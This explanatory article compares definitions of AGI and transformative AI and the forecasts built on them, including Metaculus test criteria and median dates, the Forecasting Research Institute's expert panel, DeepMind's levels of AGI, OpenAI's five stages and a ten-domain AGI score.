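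Davidson first estimated how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all the tasks than AI that can do the first 20%. His central estimate was 10,000 times as much, based on evidence such as how animals' behavior changes with brain size. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth in Alexander's comparison, that increase would take about seven years. The model gives a shorter interval because AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work attracts investment and helps design chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster.

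A longer interval might give a government more warning. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to be able to do all cognitive work in 2040, but one expects the 20% threshold in 2028 and the other in 2038. A labor ministry could spend twelve years learning from partial automation under the first forecast, but only two under the second. Progress in the second case might still be gradual, with no sudden jump in any month. Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

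The interval can also change less than the dates when a forecast is updated. The model originally put full automation in the early 2040s, but when John Crox updated it in February 2025, he got about 2030. Alexander attributes the change to better figures for the growth of computing, but those alone brought the date forward only to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In his central scenario, AI can do at least 20% of those tasks by the end of 2026 and automate the broader economy by the end of 2028. The arrival date moved by more than a decade, while the interval shrank from about three years to about two. The comparison is loose because his lower threshold covers only AI research, but someone who had planned around the interval would have had less to revise.

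It is hard to tell when AI has passed the 20% threshold, because the threshold concerns what AI could do, and employment figures don't measure that. Crox thought any estimate from 1% to 10% was reasonable for the systems available at the time. A ministry might not learn that its warning period had begun until much of it was over.

### Levels of transformation

Davidson divided the capability that leads to transformation, while Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone divided the transformation itself by scale. In their abstract for *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, they point out that some people used the term for change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others for change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. They kept "transformative AI" for the smaller change and called the larger one "radically transformative". Their fuller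 paper, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), added a lower level, "narrowly transformative", for AI that changes mainly one area of society.

On this scale, Karnofsky and Cotra were forecasting radically transformative AI. Open Philanthropy had seen the same risk of confusion and published a note stressing that by "transformative AI" it meant something far larger than what people usually mean by transformative technologies or a "fourth industrial revolution". A survey respondent thinking of electricity could reasonably give a date decades earlier than one thinking of the Industrial Revolution.

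The levels indicate roughly how large the change is, but the boundaries between them rest on historical analogy. Electricity was part of industrialization, so an observer in 1900 would have struggled to say which level it belonged to. Cotra's threshold of a tenfold increase in growth is much easier to check, though it would exclude a transformation that mostly changed who holds power.

### What "precipitates" leaves open

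Zach Stein-Perlman, who has written about how to choose a target for AI forecasts, objects to the word "precipitates" in Karnofsky's definition. Suppose the AI of 2025 would bring about a change like the Industrial Revolution in ten years if AI then stopped improving, and the AI of 2026 would do it in one. The AI of 2026 brings about the change in 2027, but the AI of 2025 was also capable of it. If that capability is enough, transformative AI arrived in 2025, and a forecaster who thinks today's systems would eventually transform society has to say that it is already here. Otherwise, the AI of 2025 fails to qualify only because a better system came along.

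Stein-Perlman also finds it odd that the same software could be transformative in one world but not in another where, for example, a government banned it or companies were slow to adopt it.

A time limit would solve part of this problem. AI could count as transformative if it would bring about the change within, say, five years even if AI stopped improving. The AI of 2026 would then qualify, but the AI of 2025 would not. But because AI keeps improving, nobody could observe what the 2025 system would have done by itself, so a referee would have to use a model of the economy to decide whether it qualified.

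The best reply is that decisions depend on effects. Karnofsky wanted to know whether AI could change enough lives to deserve a grantmaker's money, which did not depend on which year's system gets the credit. In Stein-Perlman's example, anyone deciding where to invest or what to study needs to know that the world will be very different in 2027. The date also depends on laws and adoption, but this is an advantage because the consequences people are preparing for depend on them too. Forecasters can avoid the puzzle about credit by dating the change itself, such as the year when the economy starts doubling every two and a half years, instead of the AI that causes it.

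This reply works for grantmakers and others who plan around transformation rather than capability or deployment. It doesn't help someone who has to act before the system exists. A regulator who wants safeguards on the AI of 2026 needs them ready in 2026, but at the new growth rate the economy would not complete its first doubling until about 2029.

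## Forecasting questions with fixed rules at Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute

The forecasting website Metaculus defines general AI by lists of tests, so a referee doesn't have to work out what caused a change in the whole economy, as they would to decide whether transformative AI had arrived. Since 2020, volunteers have forecast when a single AI system will pass every test on a list. There is an easier list for a "weakly general" system and a harder one for the "first general AI system". In October 2026, Metaculus showed median forecasts of September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one.

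The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, asks when most members of a panel will agree that AGI exists. The experts' median date was 2050, assuming that this happens before 2100.

### The tests for a weakly general system

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. (Metaculus gives only his first name.) One system must be able to do all of the following:

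- Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with it. The test must be of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve by common sense.
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. In 2016 that took a score of 600 out of 800.
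- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours' worth of play.

Current models almost certainly pass the common-sense and math tests. OpenAI reported an SAT math score of 700 for GPT-4 in 2023. According to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick counts the Winograd challenge among the milestones that models such as GPT-4.5 have reached. One wording of the math rule could still be hard to meet because it allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and developers who train on much of the internet would struggle to show that a model had seen so few. Another wording drops this limit.

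The Turing test is harder to settle because nobody is currently running it. The online post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* says that the Loebner Prize last ran in 2019, in a very different format. It rates the Turing test as the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail. Mollick thinks GPT-4.5 already performs well enough to have won. But Metaculus's administrators have said they expect reasonably well-informed judges who press the system, and a chatbot that convinces people in casual conversation might not convince those judges.

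The choice of prize had caused trouble before. In September 2021, five people answered Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), with a median forecast of July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as "ambiguous" a month later, presumably because the prize no longer existed.

The evidence for *Montezuma's Revenge* is indirect. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a scorecard of predictions about AI, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps. But *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps, while *Pokémon Red* lets the player take any amount of time to choose a move. No developer seems to have published an attempt by a general-purpose model within the 100-hour limit.

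The system must also be unified, which rules out a bundle of separate programs that each pass one test. For example, it should be able to explain its answer to a math problem or describe what is happening in the Atari game. A trader on the betting site Manifold gave this rule and the game as reasons to bet "no" on the site's question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*

A company could resolve the question without running any of the tests in public. Under the rules on Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early page for the same question, a credible statement by the developers is enough. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it. The question was still open in October 2026, probably more because no company has much to gain from testing its best model on a defunct chatbot contest and a 1984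 game than because the models lack the ability.

### The tests for the first general system

The question about the first general system, which opened in August 2020, replaces all four tests with harder ones. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces them for its own traders:

- Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges have instructions to unmask the machine.
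- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. Others may supply the robot hardware.
- Answer at least 90% of questions correctly, averaged over all the subjects in a large multiple-choice test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and at least 75% in every single subject.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS, counting only the first answer to each.

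Models have reached the 90% average on the multiple-choice test, and OpenAI reported about 92% for its o1 model in 2024. Metaculus seems to have dropped the stricter requirement of at least 75% in every subject, since the copy of the rules from March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* includes the average but not the minimum.

The programming test may be impossible to pass as written. *Forecasting AGI*, an Alignment Forum analysis of these questions, warns that APPS may contain errors. If more than a tenth of the problems had faulty answers, a perfect programmer would score below 90%. Developers now use newer tests, and no APPS score for a 2026 model seems to be public.

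*Forecasting AGI* predicts that robotics will be the last obstacle if APPS turns out to have few errors. A system would need to assemble the model car only once, but nobody appears to have demonstrated this. Another Metaculus question also suggests that forecasters don't expect the Turing test to be the last requirement met. In October 2025, the median date for passing a long, informed, adversarial Turing test was May 2029, about four years before the median for the general system. The comparison is rough because only 175 people had forecast the Turing test, against about 1,800 for the general system.

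The unified-system rule could matter more here. A language model might pass the three tests of conversation, knowledge and programming but leave the car assembly to a separate program that controls the robot. The rules exclude a system "cobbled together" from specialized parts, but it is enough for the system to report its progress and identify objects during assembly. A language model connected to a robot controller might do both, so a referee would have to decide whether it counts as one system.

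### The median dates

The forecast dates for both questions moved much earlier in the questions' first years. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that the median for the weak AGI question moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. Sarma and colleagues write that Metaculus's forecasts overall fell from 50 years away to five, even for the question with a robotics test. Since mid-2025 the two medians have moved less, and not always in the same direction.

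| Copy of the Metaculus page | Median for the weakly general system | Median for the first general system |
|---|---|---|
| July 18, 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| August 31, 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 20, 2025 | May 2027 | October 2033 |
| October 30, 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 15, 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 20, 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| July 26, 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
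| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

From August 2025 to July 2026, the weak median moved to a date 16 months later, although AI models were clearly improving. It then moved almost a year earlier within about three months.

### Why the weak date moved later

Part of the delay may come from a broader loss of confidence that AGI will arrive soon. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, compared the AGI forecasts of well-known people and found that many moved later between 2025 and 2026. They included the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Peter Wildeford, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But that should also have pushed back the median for the general system, which instead moved a year earlier between October 2025 and July 2026. Within ten days in October 2025, the weak median moved five months later while the general one moved four months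 earlier, and news about AI progress is unlikely to explain these opposite movements.

The passage of time is a better explanation. In July 2025, forecasters gave the weakly general system a 25% chance of arriving by late December 2025, 50% by May 2027 and 75% by May 2030. If December passes, the question stays open and forecasters change nothing else, they have to spread the 25% they had put on earlier dates over the remaining dates in proportion. The new median is then the date at which the old forecast reached 62.5%, which is the expired 25% plus half of the remaining 75%. That is halfway between the old 50% and 75% marks, or roughly November 2028.

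The actual median in June 2026 was June 2028, so the passage of time without a resolution is enough to explain the whole delay. Better models may have kept the delay from growing longer. The passage of time also explains why the forecast for the general system moved differently. In October 2025, forecasters gave that system only a 25% chance of arriving by October 2028, so they can have put little probability on the months that followed.

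This is an inference from the shape of the forecasts. Metaculus doesn't publish each forecaster's reasons, and its list of "key factors", which users vote on, does little to explain the forecasts. For example, one of the leading factors for the weak question in October 2025 was AI becoming a student at an art university in Vienna. Some forecasters may also have noticed that nobody was running the tests, which would affect the date in the same way as doubting that the models could pass them.

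Both medians have moved earlier again since July 2026, the general one by almost two years, which looks more like a reaction to progress. By October, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the weakly general system would arrive by September 23, 2026, a date that had already passed. On the general question, the official date is the day somebody first publicly describes the qualifying system, even if the judges approve it much later. If the same applies to the weak question, forecasters can reasonably think that a qualifying system is already public and that nobody has checked whether it qualifies.

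### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, economists and policy researchers. It also includes *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the survey from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

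FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This is a demanding standard. A system that could do only 80% of the tasks in even one office job would not qualify as AGI. It is compared with people who are better than nine out of ten of their colleagues, and it has to be on sale, so a model that a company keeps to itself doesn't count. The definition is more lenient in two other respects, since it excludes physical work and allows the system to cost more than a person. High-level machine intelligence, the target in the AI Impacts surveys, has to be cheaper than human workers.

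Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists, and then the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave an 80% probability and, on that assumption, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, because 80% × 50% = 40%. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, since 80% × 62.5% = 50%. A straight line between the experts' conditional figures for 2050 and 2065 reaches 62.5% around 2057. FRI's heading for this result describes a "median forecast that it will occur by 2050", so someone who reads only the heading will place the unconditional median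 about seven years too early.

The multiplication is only approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose three panelists give AGI an 80%, 90% and 60% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 30%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does arrive before 2100. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's two answers gives 24%, 45% and 54% for AGI by 2050, with a median of 45%. To get an exact figure, FRI would have to multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

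A panel median also hides a lot of disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that differences between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in forecasts across all the panel's questions, with the rest coming from each expert's stated uncertainty. The wide range from 2039 to 2065 is therefore probably narrower than the range of opinion in the group.

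The experts may be too cautious about the near future. In the same survey, they forecast the length of software tasks that the best model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes. One fast-moving benchmark is weak evidence about a date around 2050, but it suggests the experts had underestimated how quickly models were improving.

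### Fixed tests and panel judgment

A list of tests can be too easy in some ways and too hard in others. *Forecasting AGI* points out that a system could pass Metaculus's general tests and still be unable to replace remote workers, because it can't act independently for long enough. A system that does all purely intellectual work might also exist years before any robot assembles the model car. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* implied a 76% chance that the system that settles the question won't deserve the name AGI, but only a handful of people had traded on it, so the percentage means little.

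Metaculus's other forecasts suggest that superintelligence will arrive before general AI, which only makes sense if the tests for general AI, such as the one with the model car, measure something else. In October 2026, forecasters expected a superintelligent AI 28 months after the weakly general system. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first *general* system. The comparison is rough because medians don't add up exactly and far fewer people had answered the question about superintelligence.

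Fixed rules are supposed to make up for this by being predictable, and to some extent they do. Anyone can check a published APPS score against the 90% mark. But despite their precise numbers, Metaculus's rules still depend partly on human judgment. Its administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed, and a committee can settle the general question by majority vote. The 75% minimum has also disappeared, so people who forecast the general system in 2021 and in 2026 may not have been forecasting quite the same thing.

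A panel can consider evidence that nobody thought of when the question was written. If AI were doing most office work in 2040, panelists could say that AGI had arrived even if nobody had revived a chatbot contest to test it. But their idea of AGI could change over the years. They might take impressive systems for granted and expect more, or get used to companies calling their products AGI and expect less. FRI limits this by writing down its conditions and fixing the human standard at the level of 2025, so the standard does not rise if professionals get better at their jobs by using AI.

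But nobody is likely to test an AI system on 90% of the tasks in every office occupation, so panelists would have to base much of their verdict on impressions. FRI's descriptions of AGI also vary somewhat. A footnote on the results page describes it as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the top performer is much harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, so a panelist who remembered the footnote could vote no on a system that meets the main definition.

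The answers are also easy to misread because the question is about other people's opinions. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks most of the panel won't agree it has arrived until 2045 should answer 2045. According to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after readers found an error in how it had presented a similar forecast of the panel's later judgments.

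FRI planned LEAP as a three-year survey, but its AGI question runs until 2100. Unless FRI extends the panel or names a successor, there will be no panelists to vote in 2050, so forecasters have to imagine what a panel like the present one would say.

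## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a series of thresholds that a forecaster could date separately, unlike the single threshold that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, classify AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. They took the idea of levels from the standard scale for self-driving cars. Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI two decades earlier, is a co-author.

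### The grid

The grid has two columns. A *narrow* system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a *general* system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows are six levels of performance.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through a website |
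| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and Llama 2 in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The grammar checker Grammarly | None in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue | None in 2023 |
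| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None in 2023 |

The first version of the paper called Level 4 "virtuoso". A general system at Level 5 would be a superintelligence.

From Level 2 upward, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Benjamin Todd supports this choice in *Do we already have AGI?*, arguing that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not randomly selected people. This choice makes Competent AGI more impressive than its name suggests. An average lawyer is usually a poor programmer and translator, but a Competent AGI would have to match the average practitioner of most such skills at once.

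### Capability, potential and autonomy

Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. Under these principles, a definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it works. It should cover both breadth and performance, leave out physical tasks, and depend on a system's potential rather than its deployment. The tests should resemble tasks people value in real life, and the definition should describe a path rather than a single endpoint.

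Under the principle about capabilities, a system can be AGI without being conscious or thinking like a person. The principle about potential places the grid at the capability stage, before deployment and transformation, so a system that performs the required tasks in a laboratory qualifies even if laws or safety concerns prevent its deployment. Morris and colleagues criticize the phrase "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter partly because a system might have to be deployed before it creates any value.

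A system's potential can be hard to separate from its use. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert because it drew better than most people could. They add that it may only have been Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best pictures. Their principle about potential supports the Expert rating, but they also want tests to approximate performance in real use, which would support Competent.

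"Levels of AGI" puts autonomy on a separate scale that describes how people and AI divide the work. At Level 0, people do everything. At Level 1, AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker. At Level 2, it is a consultant that people call on for substantial tasks, such as summarizing documents, and at Level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At Level 4, AI leads the work with human guidance, and at Level 5 it is an agent that works on its own. Better systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose a lower one. For example, a hospital could use an Exceptional AGI only as a consultant. A forecast of Exceptional AGI is therefore not a forecast that machines will work unsupervised. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, includes autonomy in its definition of AGI.

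### Classifying GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is a useful test of the grid. We first have to decide whether it belongs in the narrow or the general column. Astra can write, program and solve mathematical problems, but Morris and colleagues also require a general system to learn new skills and know when to ask for help.

The evidence on learning depends on which software is counted as part of Astra. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games, ARC Prize measured a score of 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind framework, recommends evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools. It acknowledges that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software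 around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Either score is probably enough to put Astra in the general column.

Next we need Astra's percentile among skilled adults at each task. Nobody seems to have published such percentiles for a broad range of tasks, so we will use made-up ones. Suppose the list has ten tasks. Astra reaches the 90th percentile at six, including programming and translation, and falls between the 50th and 90th at two more. At the last two, learning a job over several months and reading complicated diagrams, it is about as good as an unskilled person.

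The last step is to find the highest level that Astra reaches on "most" tasks. If "most" means more than half, Astra is an Expert AGI, because it reaches the 90th percentile on six of the ten tasks. If it means at least three quarters, Astra is Competent, because it reaches the 50th percentile on eight. If it means at least nine tenths, Astra is Emerging, the level Morris and colleagues gave ChatGPT in 2023.

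"Levels of AGI" doesn't settle what share of tasks a system must be able to do to reach a level. Its rule for the levels uses "most", and its discussion of testing uses "the majority". It then says the required share is likely to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, and leaves the number to future research. It also says that anyone can show a system is *not* AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, which seems to let a few failures outweigh a large majority of successes.

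Astra's level also depends on how finely we divide the tasks. If another researcher splits each of its two weak tasks into six smaller ones, the list has twenty tasks, and Astra reaches the 50th percentile at only eight of them. It then drops to Emerging even if "most" means more than half, although its abilities haven't changed. Splitting programming into a dozen languages could raise it again. Morris and colleagues propose no list of tasks because they think a wide range of people and organizations should help choose it.

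Todd notes that even the 2025 update of Google DeepMind's paper counts only Emerging AGI as achieved. This is weak evidence about current systems, because the updated text still dates its assessment to September 2023. Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* applies similar levels more generously. The part titled *What are AGI and superintelligence?* lists OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as "human-competitive", one step below expert level. Aguirre's standard for "human-competitive" is the average human, which is much easier to meet than the average specialist.

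### The levels as forecasting targets

The grid's levels are ordered, so Expert AGI can't arrive before Competent AGI as long as the tasks and the required share of them stay the same. A forecaster who thinks Expert AGI is more likely than Competent AGI by 2030 has therefore made a mistake. Using percentiles also settles which humans to compare AI with, a question that many definitions leave open.

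The levels can also show how far apart other definitions are. Morris and colleagues place the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI at Emerging, Legg's older definition at Competent and OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. If these placements are right, one person can announce AGI three levels before another will accept it. The charter's placement is debatable, though, because it only requires AI to "outperform humans" and doesn't mention the 99th percentile, which is the threshold for Exceptional.

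A forecaster would have to add a good deal to a level to make it a question that somebody can settle. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the same 90th percentile as Expert AGI, but it also fixes the share of tasks and the cost, and has a panel to decide, all of which the grid lacks. The panel's conditional median of 2050 is probably the closest thing to a date for Expert AGI. Superhuman AGI would be especially hard to verify, because nobody can test every human. Burnell and colleagues avoid using even the best score in a sample as a threshold, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

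It is also unclear why anything important should happen when AI moves from one level to the next. Morris and colleagues expect job losses around Expert AGI and the most extreme risks at Exceptional AGI and above, but they give little reason for putting these effects at the 90th or 99th percentile. An employer might replace workers with a 50th-percentile system because it is cheap, or keep them even when a 99th-percentile system is available because it fails at one essential task. A system's overall level would also not show whether it had mastered chemical engineering before ethical reasoning, which Morris and colleagues warn could make it dangerous.

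The levels are more useful for specifying what a plan covers. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) designed DeepMind's safety measures for Exceptional AGI and left superintelligence for later work. They thought it plausible that developers would build "powerful AI systems" by 2030, but they gave no probability and didn't tie the date to Exceptional AGI, so this is not quite a forecast of that level.

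According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consulting firm had forecast that a level called "competent AGI" would arrive between 2026 and 2030, and considers that it arrived with Astra. Forrester uses the term for AI that works "within a specific domain under close supervision", which would probably fall in the narrow column of DeepMind's grid. A headline that "competent AGI" has arrived therefore doesn't mean that AI has reached DeepMind's Level 2.

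### Shane Legg's two dates

Legg gives dates for two levels of his own, which he defined in a December 2025 podcast interview, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. He defined *minimal AGI* as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. *Full AGI* can do everything human minds can do, including what extraordinary people achieve, such as new theories in physics or great symphonies.

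He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. Adding that gap to 2028 gives 2031 to 2034 for full AGI, but this range isn't a median forecast because he gave no probabilities for the gap. He also said he expected full AGI within a decade.

Legg says he has held the 2028 forecast since a blog post in 2009. The listing for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview from October 2023, gives it as "AGI around 2028", without the word "minimal". Someone who read only that line and imagined a machine with Einstein's abilities would think Legg expected it several years earlier than he does. Legg finds that people who give different dates for AGI often define it differently, and that he sometimes agrees with them about what will happen.

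Legg's test for minimal AGI has two phases. The system first attempts thousands of tasks with known levels of typical human performance, and it fails if it falls short on any of them. A team with full access to its internals then spends a few months looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. If the team finds none, Legg would accept that minimal AGI has arrived.

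This is much closer to a set of resolution criteria than anything in the grid, although someone would still have to decide what people can "typically" do. Minimal AGI also differs from Competent AGI. A system that matched ordinary people at everything but knew less law than the average lawyer and less medicine than the average doctor could be minimal AGI without being Competent. Competent AGI might also fail Legg's test, for example if it beat the average specialist at 95% of tasks but couldn't count the lines meeting at a point in a diagram. Such diagrams were among the weaknesses he named in 2025, along with learning new skills over a long period. Either level could come first, so his 2028 date can't simply be applied to the grid.

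### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI has a scale of its own, which it showed to employees in July 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward \`Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024) reported that the company also planned to share it with investors. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the stages as follows:

1. *Chatbots* use conversational language.
2. *Reasoners* solve problems at a human level.
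3. *Agents* can take actions.
4. *Innovators* can aid in invention.
5. *Organizations* can do the work of an organization.

OpenAI's stages are different kinds of activity, while DeepMind's levels are degrees of performance. OpenAI also treats acting in the world as a stage of progress, whereas DeepMind covers it in a separate scale of autonomy. The published definitions include no dates.

One critic objected soon afterwards that the upper stages describe superintelligence, even though OpenAI presented the scale as a path to human-level AI. An AI that makes discoveries no human has made may be better than the best human minds, and one that replaces a whole organization does what no single person can. This objection seems right for an AI that could run a large pharmaceutical company. It is less convincing for one that could run a grocery store, or for the fourth stage as Axios words it, because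 a laboratory assistant can also "aid in invention". The definitions are too short to show whether OpenAI meant the more or the less demanding versions, which could arrive many years apart.

The same critic doubted that the stages would arrive in order, which matters more for forecasting. People without doctorates run taxi companies, and many organizations never invent anything. AI might therefore do the work of some organizations before it could contribute much to invention. A forecaster who expected that would have to give Stage 5 an earlier date than Stage 4, and it would be unclear what "reaching Stage 5" meant.

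### From levels to profiles

Burnell and colleagues, including Legg and Morris, replace the single level with a profile of ten cognitive faculties: perception, generation of outputs (such as speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give AI systems and people the same tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage of people each system outperforms in each faculty. They would keep the tasks private so that developers couldn't train on them, and have independent auditors check the results.

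A profile shows a weakness that an overall level could hide. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties, and another that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten. "All ten" is clearer than "most tasks", but testers must still decide how to combine many tasks into one score for a faculty such as memory or reasoning.

The comparison group is also now a representative sample of adults who have finished at least secondary school, whereas the 2023 grid used adults with the relevant skill. This greatly lowers the bar for rare skills. Suppose two adults in a hundred can program. A system that outperforms 99 of them beats the 98 who can't program and one of the two who can, so it is only about as good as the median programmer. The 99th percentile in the new sample would then correspond to Competent in the old grid, not Exceptional.

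Burnell and colleagues give no dates, and the profiles in their framework all describe hypothetical systems. They say that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to performance in real work, and they found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to build the missing tests.

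## The ten-domain AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides intelligence into ten domains, which differ from the ten faculties in the profile DeepMind published five months later. An AI system can earn up to 10 percentage points in each domain, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

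### The domains and how to test them

The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it over more than a century by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well, a method called factor analysis. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow abilities such as scanning a picture for a detail at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop it, is one of Hendrycks's co-authors.

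McGrew lists sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch, and built their ten domains from the rest. They also split long-term memory, a single ability on McGrew's list, into storage and retrieval, so long-term memory counts for 20 points out of 100. If it had stayed one of nine equally weighted domains, GPT-5 would have scored 61%.

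| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
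| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the center of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the color of an image as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

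Each domain's 10 points are split among several narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, a system can earn 4 points for finding the rule behind a set of examples, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks but don't provide a fixed set of questions. Testers can use the best questions available at the time and grade the answers by hand. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test, and the definition should outlast any single benchmark. But two careful graders could give the same model different totals, so a difference of a few points means little.

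### What changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with the largest gains in reasoning (7 points), mathematics (6) and auditory processing (6). A third of the total gain came from images and sound, where GPT-4 scored zero.

Neither model earned any points for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn from new experiences and keep what was learned. Adam Khoja (one of Hendrycks's co-authors) and Hiscott explain in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that developers "freeze" a model after training, so it starts every session with no memory of the last. Users partly get around this by giving the model long documents to read at once, which relies on its working memory instead. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is expensive and fails on tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

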